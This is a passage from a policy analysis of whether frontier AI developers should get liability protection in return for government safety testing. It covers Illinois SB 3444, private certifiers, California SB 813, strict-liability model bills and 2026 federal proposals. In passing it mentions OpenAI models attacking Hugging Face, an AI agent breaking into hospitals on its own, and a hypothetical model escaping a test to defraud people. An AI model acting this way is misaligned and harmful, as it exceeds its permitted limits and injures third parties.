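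The figure of 781 exaggerates the problem. It counts proposals, most of which never become law, and many dealt with topics that have little to do with frontier model security, such as deepfakes. The states that have since passed frontier safety laws have also mostly copied one another. The laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

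Supporters of preemption can answer that this agreement could end whenever a legislature changes its mind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three states already use different agencies and have different rules on audits and whistleblowers, so a company must still plan for each state.

Even if the patchwork of state laws is costly, that is a reason for one federal rule covering every developer, including those that don't let CAISI test their models. Dean Ball, who wrote the plan for private certifiers, said at the time that OpenAI was offering no national framework to replace the state laws. Lehane wanted the government to coordinate technical standards, but he described participation as purely voluntary. A company could therefore have escaped the state rules without accepting any binding federal ones. Differences between state regulations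 are also not a reason to end negligence suits, since car makers sell in every state and face fifty versions of tort law.

### An inducement with no cost to the treasury

CAISI has a budget of at most $10 million, so it can hardly buy the cooperation of companies, some of which are worth hundreds of billions. The government could instead offer legal protection, which developers want and which needs no appropriation. For a government short of money, avoiding that expense is probably the most attractive part of the case.

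The cost of legal protection falls on those who would otherwise have sued, such as hospitals. The treasury might bear some of it if public programmes pay for patients' injuries.

Supporters can reply that the hospitals give up little, because misuse claims are hard to win, and that preventing the attack would help them more than a right to sue. But if the claims are worth little to the hospitals, immunity from them is also worth little to the developer. At a 30% chance of success, immunity saves the developer $600 million, which is also what the claim is worth to the hospitals. At a 1% chance, both figures would fall to $20 million, and immunity would be a much weaker inducement.

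Some of the gains don't come at the hospitals' expense. Both sides save legal fees, and a developer may fear one ruinous verdict far more than its expected cost would justify. The largest gain would be preventing harm, which depends on whether the tests find real dangers and whether developers then act on them.

Immunity could also give a developer more than it needs to offset the legal risk of testing. Suppose the developer expects CAISI's report to raise its chance of losing from 30% to 35%. Taking the test then adds 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million, to its expected payment if the hospitals sue. A rule that kept the report and everything learned from it out of court would remove that $100 million. Immunity would remove the whole expected payment of 0.35 × $2 billion, or $700 million, seven times what the test added. A legislature that offered immunity would need some reason to think a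 smaller inducement wouldn't work. Lehane's own list included federal contracts and classified intelligence, which take nothing from victims, and several developers already give access without any legal protection.

### Illinois SB 3444

In August 2025 Lehane asked California's governor for a related arrangement, a safe harbour from the state's AI rules for developers that complied with federal and international frameworks. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, attacked this as "regulatory arbitrage", meaning a search for the most lenient rulebook. Six months later a bill in Illinois took up the same idea and added protection from lawsuits. It comes closer than any other bill to exchanging legal protection for government access.

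Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A critical harm occurs when a model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. The harm must also result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model itself doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

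These thresholds would have odd results. If the poisoner in the railway station seriously injured 99 people, the passenger with damaged lungs could sue the developer for negligence, but if he injured 100, the developer could use the bill as a defense against her and everyone else he hurt. The hospitals could probably still sue, because a human attacker directed the break-in. If an AI agent had attacked them on its own, the bill could protect the developer, provided at least $1 billion of their loss counted as damage to property rights. The bill would also protect companies that could afford to pay damages.

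Law professors objected mainly to the low standard of conduct. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from extreme claims in return for very little.

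### What the access clause requires

To qualify in the ordinary way, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its risk assessments. It can skip these steps for a new model if it expects no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way.

The bill also treats a developer as compliant if it has produced a similar protocol and has an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement must give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, help the agency assess matters such as cyber and biological risks, and let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market. The developer then certifies to the state's attorney general that it has such an agreement.

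The clause requires only access. The developer doesn't have to pass a test or fix what the testers find, and the agency doesn't have to test the model that later causes the harm. Access can also come after release. On a literal reading, this route also removes the duty to follow the safety protocol, because the developer need only have "produced" one.

The clause could even be read to protect developers who cause harm intentionally or recklessly. It treats the developer as having complied with the whole subsection, which contains the exclusion for such harm, so a defence lawyer might argue that an agreement with CAISI satisfies that condition too. A court would probably reject this argument because the sponsor almost certainly did not mean to protect deliberate harm, but better drafting would have prevented it from arising.

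If the exclusion does apply, victims could still cite a CAISI warning that the developer ignored as evidence of recklessness. They might never learn of the warning, though, because the agreement only has to allow the government to release information, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research. A cautious developer could also get the same protection without risking such a warning, either by publishing its own documents or by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. The bill was therefore badly designed as an incentive to give the American government access, since a developer could get the full benefit without showing CAISI anything.

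Illinois would also have given up its own residents' claims in exchange for access that benefits the whole country. The bill would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so a developer could not have relied on it for long.

### Who supported the bill, and what OpenAI says now

The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026) lists SB 3444 among more than forty AI bills on the agenda of a Senate hearing on 9 April 2026. Cutinello reported that the bill was an OpenAI initiative. Niedermeyer testified for it, and an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

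Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that good legislation should not give companies "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited his side's own poll, in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, did not mention access or safety protocols, so the poll is weak evidence of what people would think of an exchange. Cunningham himself soon said the final version was highly unlikely to contain "sweeping liability relief", PPC Land reported, citing Politico.

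Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes OpenAI's May testimony to the Illinois Senate, in which Niedermeyer wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards a common national approach, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement. This is hard to reconcile with the April statement. Protection from liability was the bill's central provision, and OpenAI can't easily claim to have been neutral about it after starting the bill and praising its approach.

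The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, the day the bill's latest deadline expired, according to the official history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July, the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, after negotiations that included OpenAI and Anthropic. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reported that both companies supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it requires leading developers to undergo annual outside audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Like SB 3444, it lets developers comply through a federal route, but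 Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the federal standard must require audits at least as rigorous as the state's. An agreement to give CAISI access would therefore not be enough.

OpenAI has kept moving in this direction. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had once opposed, Constantin reported. It still wants national standards eventually, as its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, told Moore in May. In testimony, Niedermeyer rejected the shield in one state bill but did not withdraw Lehane's 2025 request for federal liability protection, so OpenAI could still accept such protection if Congress offered it.

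## The case for private certifiers instead of a government tester

Lehane's proposal and SB 3444 would reward developers for working with a government agency. Ball's 2025 framework would instead reward them for satisfying a private certifier. Ball wrote it while a fellow at Fathom, which also sponsored SB 813, a California bill with a similar plan. He took much of the idea from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover.

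### How the scheme would work

A legislature would first create a commission to license private certifiers. In a federal version, the commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with people chosen by Congress and the president. To get a licence, a certifier would have to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry. It would then publish its own safety and security standards.

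Developers could choose among the certifiers or stay out of the scheme and remain under ordinary law. Each certifier would audit its developers once a year and could end the protection of any that broke the standards. The commission would audit the certifiers, decide periodically whether to renew their licences, and revoke the licence of any that had been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

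A certified developer would be immune from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. So the ten hospitals could not recover damages for ordinary carelessness. They would have to show something like an extreme lack of care, and a missing filter might not be enough.

The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was similar, so certification would probably not have protected OpenAI. The developer would also still have its duties under statutes. A harder case is an AI agent that breaks into a hospital while doing a legitimate job for a customer. The protection covers only misuse, so the hospital could probably sue, but the developer might argue that the customer's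 careless instructions were misuse.

Ball prefers full protection because it gives developers the strongest reason to join, but he also offers weaker versions. One would fully protect developers only when an incident caused less than, say, $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, they would have a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Unlike under a cap on damages, a developer would pay nothing for $499 million of damage but could owe the full amount for $501 million. A neutral party would have to measure the damage before the lawsuit, since the figure would decide which rule applied. Another version would replace full protection with the rebuttable presumption for every claim, though Ball expects some developers would then stay out.

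### Why not a government agency or a jury?

People who worry about a central AI regulator often fear that developers will capture it. Ball worries at least as much about capture by doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose work AI threatens. These groups could press a single regulator to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review a model's output. Several competing certifiers, concerned only with injury and property damage, would be harder to capture. This is mainly an argument against a regulator with broad powers. CAISI can't order developers to do anything, so lobbyists have less to gain from influencing it, although they would have more to gain if its tests decided lawsuits.

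His practical objections apply to CAISI more directly. Governments are slow to adopt new technology, and supervising AI will probably require using AI. Congress also underfunds agencies it supports. For example, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan backing but too little money and outdated computer systems. Ball thinks philanthropists would fund private bodies better. He also expects developers to share more information with a neutral private body than with an agency that might pass it to an aggressive regulator. He concedes that the American and British institutes hired able experts. But CAISI has since lost two directors within months, which supports his doubts about relying on one public office.

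Ball argues against relying on the courts. He says AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Negligence law asks whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any harm is a foreseeable use of intelligence. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran partly on an Anthropic model, and anyone it harmed would have found Anthropic the easiest company to sue, whether or not Anthropic was to blame. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them.

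The comparison with electricity is not very convincing. A power company can't tell a burglar's drill from a carpenter's, but a developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can often close abusive accounts. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas his own scheme would be voluntary.

He also points out that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a cheaper way to compensate people, but his framework has no compensation fund, so the hospitals would get nothing rather than half. His point about expertise is stronger, since a certifier that inspects developers every year should understand AI safety better than a jury, although the jury would know what had gone wrong.

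### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers who choose their own certifier might pick the least demanding one. Ball answers that when a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection. A developer would therefore have reason to avoid a certifier that tolerated bad practice at other companies.

How well this works depends on how long a developer would go without protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves the developer $20 million a year in safety work, and a year without protection would cost the developer $100 million. The developer would avoid that certifier only if it thought the chance of revocation was above 20% a year. If it could get a new certificate in three months, it would lose only $25 million, and the chance of revocation would have to be above 80%.

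The commission might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence. There are few frontier developers, and if most of them used the same certifier, careful and careless companies would lose their liability protection together. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument. He doesn't specify whether revocation would reopen claims for harm that had already happened. If it didn't, the hospitals whose losses revealed a bad certifier would still be unable to sue for ordinary carelessness.

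The grounds for revocation are also weak. A certifier that conscientiously applied a low standard would not obviously be negligent. The commission could decline to renew its licence, but could not simply impose a higher standard, because it would have no broad power to write rules. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later judge certifiers by results, such as how many injuries their clients' models had caused. That might work for common harms, but it would reveal little about rare disasters, because a bad certifier could easily go ten years without one.

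Ball leaves open who would pay the certifiers. If developers paid, a strict certifier would risk losing one of its very few customers. His safeguards apply to the certifiers' staff, who might have to sell their shares in AI companies. The law could also limit how many came from the industry or keep recent industry employees off the board. These rules would not remove the pressure to keep a client. A legislature could instead charge developers a levy and have the commission pay the certifiers, or require certifiers to deposit money that they would lose if they were negligent.

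### How California dropped the legal protection

On 26 March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney amended California's SB 813 to propose private certification of AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The attorney general would license the certifiers for three years at a time. Defendants would have an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage if the model held a certification from one of them at the time of the injury.

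The bill gave defendants more protection than Ball's plan. Its defence wasn't limited to misuse by customers, and it excluded only intentional misconduct, so it covered reckless defendants too. The defence also depended on certification of the model rather than the company, which would have invited disputes over later versions. But the bill was stricter with certifiers. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's licence if a model it had certified caused significant harm, without having to show that the certifier had been negligent.

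The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill with amendments on 29 April, and the text of 1 May replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Claimants could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. A certificate would have defeated the hospitals' claim under the March text, but under the May text the hospitals could probably have reached a jury with an expert who testified that the developer had left out a cheap filter.

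The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on 23 May. On 5 January 2026 McNerney removed the presumption and gave the attorney general's licensing role to a new commission. The committee passed the new version on 22 January, and the full Senate passed it five days later.

McNerney's reason for removing the presumption is unclear. The committee had warned that the presumption might encourage lawsuits and make them more complex, at a cost of about $10,500 for each day in court, though a presumption that favours defendants seems unlikely to encourage people to sue them. Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent people suing companies, opposed the bill at some stage, according to an undated CalMatters list of positions. McNerney may well have given up the presumption to get the stalled bill moving. But the same amendments also relieved the attorney general of potentially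 expensive work, so the presumption may not have been the main obstacle.

In July an Assembly committee added a sentence on how courts should treat audits, and in August legislators dropped the proposed commission. The bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 37 to 0 on 30 August, and the governor signed it on 9 September. Anthropic supported the final bill even though it no longer offered developers any protection from lawsuits.

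The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, though an organisation may still fear losing a client. The text no longer lists harm caused by a model an organisation had approved as a ground for revoking that organisation's status.

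### What an audit now means in court

Under the law, if an audit followed an identified standard, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. If the hospitals sued in California, they would face no presumption and no new defence. The audit would only be evidence, as under the weakest rule described earlier, and the hospitals could reply that the auditor had missed the danger or that the developer had ignored a warning. California judges could already admit most evidence of this kind, so the clause probably changes little beyond making it harder to argue that an audit is irrelevant.

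An audit may also reveal little about the model. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A developer could have excellent controls on paper and still have a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computer systems. It is unclear whether a direct test of the model's abilities would count as an audit under the law. The clause also doesn't require the auditor to have state approval, so state approval has no special effect in court.

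Under the law, an audit can either lower or raise the damages a developer expects to pay. Suppose that without an audit the developer has a 30% chance of losing the hospitals' $2 billion case. A clean audit lowers the chance to 25%, which saves $100 million in expected damages. An audit that finds a fault the developer never fixes raises it to 40%, which costs $200 million. Ignoring the auditor's fee, hiring an auditor in this example pays only if the developer thinks a clean result is more than twice as likely as a bad one. The clause therefore appeals most to developers that are already confident in their safety work. Under the March 2025 text, a certificate would have saved the developer the full $600 million in expected damages.

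Declining an audit could also be risky. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the bill partly because the clause might lead courts to expect audits that are meant to be voluntary, according to CalMatters. This is plausible because the law says it doesn't create liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, so the hospitals could still argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor. If that argument succeeds, fear of lawsuits will push developers towards audits even if audits bring no legal protection. The new Illinois law will require the largest developers to get annual audits anyway, so their choice may be whether those audits follow a standard that California has identified.

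### What a government-run version could learn

Ball's design avoids some weaknesses of a bargain with CAISI. Developers would have to meet published standards, whereas the federal route in SB 3444 required little more than access and a published protocol. Certifying the company would also avoid most disputes over which version of a model was tested. If one certifier failed, developers could move to another, while a bargain with CAISI would depend on a single small office.

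But a private certifier would face the same basic difficulty as CAISI. It would have to decide before any harm occurred whether a developer was careful enough, and its mistakes would hurt people who had no say in choosing it. If the available tests can't detect a danger, competition among testers won't help much. Politics would still matter, because the president would appoint some of the commission's members.

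Private certifiers also can't easily replace the government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign attackers. Ball's own list of safeguards worth encouraging includes letting the government test models for national security risks before release. A certifier could require this testing for its certificate. CAISI would then test the model, and the certifier would judge whether the developer had responded adequately to the results.

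The June 2026 House discussion draft would instead have CAISI license private verifiers and require large frontier developers to retain one to check their compliance and how they handle risks, according to a committee analysis on the CalMatters page. So, as with the November 2026 bill on mandatory testing, Congress would not need to offer legal protection to get developers to take part.

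## The case for keeping developers fully liable

Many opponents of the exchange argue that protecting developers from lawsuits would do harm, because lawsuits are the main way to make them pay for injuring strangers. Some want to keep liability as it is or make it stricter. Others want the government to test models whether or not developers agree, and still let people sue if a tested model harms them.

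### Making the developer pay for the risk

A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, while people who never used the model bear part of the risk. The ten hospitals had no contract with the developer and no say in its release date. Their right to sue makes their possible $2 billion loss a cost to the developer. Fines are usually much smaller. Under the House's FRONTIER Act, most violations would carry a fine of at most $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a developer that broke one rule for a month would owe no more than about $30 million. A fine also requires an existing rule, whereas negligence law can cover dangers that no regulator foresaw.

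Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor who criticised SB 3444, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence law is too lenient. Courts ask whether a developer failed to take a particular precaution, but seldom whether it should have released the model at all. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, a developer could take every known precaution, release a dangerous model anyway and owe nothing for the damage. Weil wants courts to treat training and releasing such models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. A developer would then have to consider the risk that remained after all its precautions, and might delay the release.

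The category of abnormally dangerous activities fits some AI cases better than others. An AI agent that attacks a hospital without being told to is fairly similar to an explosion that gets out of control. The ten hospitals' case is harder to fit because a criminal chose to use the model against them. American courts have generally refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, partly because the harm comes from what buyers do with them.

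A legislature could settle the question by statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published two model bills for state legislatures. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Smaller incidents within twelve months could be counted together to reach these thresholds. SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected developers from liability for harm at about this level or above.

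Closing ten hospitals for weeks would arguably be a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If so, the hospitals could sue under the institute's bill without showing $1 billion in property damage or identifying a filter the developer had left out. But they would still have to prove causation, which is the hardest part of most misuse cases, and the bill does little to make that easier to prove.

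However, strict liability would reduce the legal risk of letting CAISI test a model. In the earlier example, a bad report raised the developer's chance of losing from 30% to 35%, mainly because it could help prove carelessness. If the hospitals no longer had to prove carelessness, the report would harm the developer less. They could still use it to show that the model gave the attacker real help, or to seek punitive damages for recklessness. A developer that was going to be liable anyway would also have more reason to want the government's help finding faults.

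### Testing as evidence of a defective product

The Future of Life Institute's second bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. It would define a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, settling a question that American courts have only begun to address. A claimant would still have to show that the model was defective, but the court would have to consider how the developer had tested it.

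The bill lists what the court should look for. Testers should be independent and have enough expertise, time and access to find foreseeable failures, including ways around the model's safeguards. They should check human controls in realistic conditions, and the developer should test again after a major change to the model. The developer must also keep its test results for at least six years. If it can't produce them, the court may assume that they would have hurt its case.

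A thorough CAISI test would therefore help a developer in court, and a developer that had refused one would have to show that its own testing was as independent as CAISI's. The bill gives developers a reason to accept testing without taking away anyone's right to sue. But compliance with a regulation or an industry standard alone would not defeat a claim, so even the most careful developer could still face a trial. The rule that a harmful output counts as part of the product could also conflict with free speech protections, at least where the output is information, like the advice in the mushroom guide.

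No state appears to have enacted either bill by December 2026. They came out after most legislatures had finished their work for the year.

### Slower releases and losses that nobody can insure

Strict liability could delay models that would do more good than harm. A model that finds flaws in hospital software may prevent many attacks, but the developer can charge for only part of that benefit. If it has to pay for all the damage its models do, it may hold back some that are worth releasing. Supporters of strict liability can answer that the government could pay for useful models directly, as it does for some medicines, which would be fairer than making the victims of attacks subsidise them. That is right in principle, but legislatures find it easier to limit lawsuits than to fund such payments.

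Uncertainty makes the problem worse, and parts of the institute's catastrophe bill would add to that uncertainty. The bill sets no numerical threshold for a "significant disruption" of infrastructure, so a power cut of a few hours might count. If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could collect full damages from any of them. A developer that released an open-weight model would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified copies. Few companies with much to lose would publish a frontier model's weights on those terms. The bill would also apply wherever the harm occurred if the model had been available in the enacting state, so one state could set the rule for the whole country unless the courts stopped it.

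These are good reasons to draft the bill more narrowly but weaker reasons to give developers immunity, since a legislature could reduce the uncertainty by defining the covered harms more clearly or capping damages.

The worst catastrophes would also cost more than any developer could pay. Insurers would struggle to cover them because they have no past claims from which to calculate a premium, and one disaster could produce thousands of claims at once. The institute's own bill describes losses too large for victims or downstream companies to insure against, and developers might not be able to insure against them either.

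Weil's answer is to charge developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. The same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $50 million. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay 0.1 × $10 billion, or $1 billion, for the catastrophic risk. In general the extra damages would be

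D = (P × L) / q

where P is the probability of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and q is the probability of the smaller accident. Weil would allow these damages without proof of malice or recklessness.

A court could hardly carry out this calculation. A jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that had never happened, and the method fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first. The damages in the example are also 200 times the actual loss, while the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. Weil also proposes making developers buy insurance in proportion to the harm their models could do. That is more practical, but if no insurer would sell a policy, the requirement would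 amount to a ban.

The limits of insurance are a weak argument for immunity. A developer that could never pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe gains little from immunity against that claim. Immunity is worth much more in a case like the hospitals', where a large developer might well be able to pay the $2 billion. The limits of insurance better support the conclusion that lawsuits are not enough for the worst cases, and that somebody should examine the model before it does any damage.

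### Compulsory testing with lawsuits behind it

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed such a system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The federal government would set minimum safety standards for the few developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Officials would test their models and inspect their safety practices. A standing team would watch each developer, much as the Federal Reserve watches the largest banks. The tests would cover models that a developer uses only internally, so officials might have examined the OpenAI models before they attacked Hugging Face.

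If officials found an imminent danger, they could order a developer to stop work on a model or withdraw it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Private verifiers could later take over some inspections. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would limit how much of a verifier's income could come from any one developer. These payment rules would reduce the commercial pressure on verifiers, a problem that Ball's plan leaves largely unresolved.

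Under full liability, no test result would give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour. Testing and lawsuits would each make up for a weakness in the other. Damages can't bring back people killed by a chemical weapon, but a test might prevent the attack. A test can also miss a danger, and the developer, who is the most likely to notice it afterwards, would have less reason to look if passing the test had ended its liability.

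OpenAI proposed something similar, though with a weaker test, in its federal blueprint of 2 June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) went through the blueprint provision by provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the proposal, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

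On lawsuits, the blueprint calls for accountability for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI had already taken this position on SB 3444, and the blueprint extends it to federal law, departing from Lehane's March 2025 request. If OpenAI will accept compulsory testing without general protection from lawsuits, it is harder to argue that Congress must offer that protection to get developers' models tested.

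OpenAI has ruled out a blanket safe harbour, but not a narrower one. Khan points out that the blueprint does not define the standard of care or who could sue, and leaves open whether compliance would be a defence or only evidence of care. She also worries that tying liability to "severe harms" would leave victims of lesser harms without a remedy. OpenAI asks Congress to preserve liability for severe harms, and does not ask it to abolish liability for anything else. But a statute that copied the blueprint's wording could still start years of argument about whether developers are liable for lesser harms.

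### Compulsory testing needs a capable agency

CAISI could not run either system on its present budget. OpenAI's plan sets a fixed deadline, so the busier CAISI was, the more models would reach the public before their tests were finished. Khan would prefer a limited extension when CAISI runs late. She thinks the main expenses are staff who could earn far more in industry and secure facilities for classified work, since testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. She cites the roughly $100 million a year implied by the June House draft, and doubts that even this would easily pay for testing every model on time.

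She also worries that Congress might displace state safety laws before reliable federal tests exist, which could leave a long period with neither. Congress can displace the laws in a day, but developing the tests could take years. In 2022 Congress required companies to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents counted.

There are only about five frontier developers, so Khan thinks government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner than anyone could build a private industry of assessors. ARI expects the government to run short of time before it runs short of expertise. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than either, because a president who can reshape CAISI at will could use compulsory tests to delay a company he disliked. ARI claims the Trump administration already holds up releases on unspecified criteria. To limit that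 power, ARI would write the criteria into law and have a court review their use.

An incapable agency would probably be a worse problem for the exchange of immunity for testing than for a compulsory system. If CAISI tests a model badly under a compulsory system, the developer loses some time but the hospitals can still sue, whereas they lose their claim if the same test earns the developer immunity.

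### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed federal proposal in June as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the act would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but kept state laws of general application. The hospitals could therefore still have sued for negligence. A state law modelled on the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would have been more likely to be displaced, because that bill applies only to AI developers and attaches liability to development itself.

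The sponsors then divided the draft into several bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. A strict liability law would be more likely to survive the new bill, because it imposes none of the transparency, audit or reporting duties that the bill would override. Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's rewrite, which would spare stricter state laws.

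Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, with Majority Leader John Thune also involved. The draft that Stan described in September would have let the government block unsafe models. By the end of that month the talks had stalled, and Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz will lose his chairmanship when the Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Senator Blackburn's draft would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

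Anthropic published a framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares it to the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, because the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. ARI reports that Google has published a blueprint too, but ARI does not describe its terms.

| Proposal | Is testing compulsory? | Does it displace state regulation? | Do private lawsuits survive? | Position in December 2026 |
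|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | Private audits every six months | Yes, laws on AI development, for three years | Yes, under general law | Divided into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private assessments for the largest developers | Yes, on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Probably, against developers; mostly not against verifiers | Trahan is rewriting it |
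| Blackburn draft (March) | Audits for political bias; other testing unclear | Only where state law conflicts | Yes, with new federal claims | Apparently still a draft |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks | Unclear; the government could block unsafe models | Yes | Unclear; the draft has a duty of care | No bill apparent |
| House Democratic draft (October) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, and it would make them easier | Apparently still a draft |
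| Gottheimer bill (November) | Yes, by the National Security Agency | Unclear | Unclear | Not enacted |
| OpenAI blueprint (June) | Yes, by CAISI, without power to block | Yes, on the same frontier risks | Yes for severe harms; otherwise unclear | Company proposal |
| Anthropic framework (June) | Yes, with power to block | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic opposed SB 3444 | Company proposal |
| ARI blueprint (August) | Yes, by government examiners | Only where federal rules are at least as protective | Yes, in full | Advocacy proposal |

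None of these proposals is known to offer developers immunity in return for testing. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does contain an immunity, but it protects the private verifiers who would assess the largest developers. As introduced, the bill would bar almost every claim against a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The hospitals therefore could not recover their equipment costs from a verifier, even if it had deliberately ignored the danger. Trahan's office leaves the immunity out of its summary of the bill.

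The sponsors may have feared that no one would become a verifier if a single mistake could lead to a billion-dollar claim. The bill would instead discipline verifiers by requiring the government to revoke their licences if they approved inadequate safeguards. ARI would also allow verifiers some liability protection at first, while government examiners checked the same developers. But it would remove that protection once the public depended mainly on verifiers, because a careless verifier could then do the most damage.

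## What voluntary testing has achieved without legal protection

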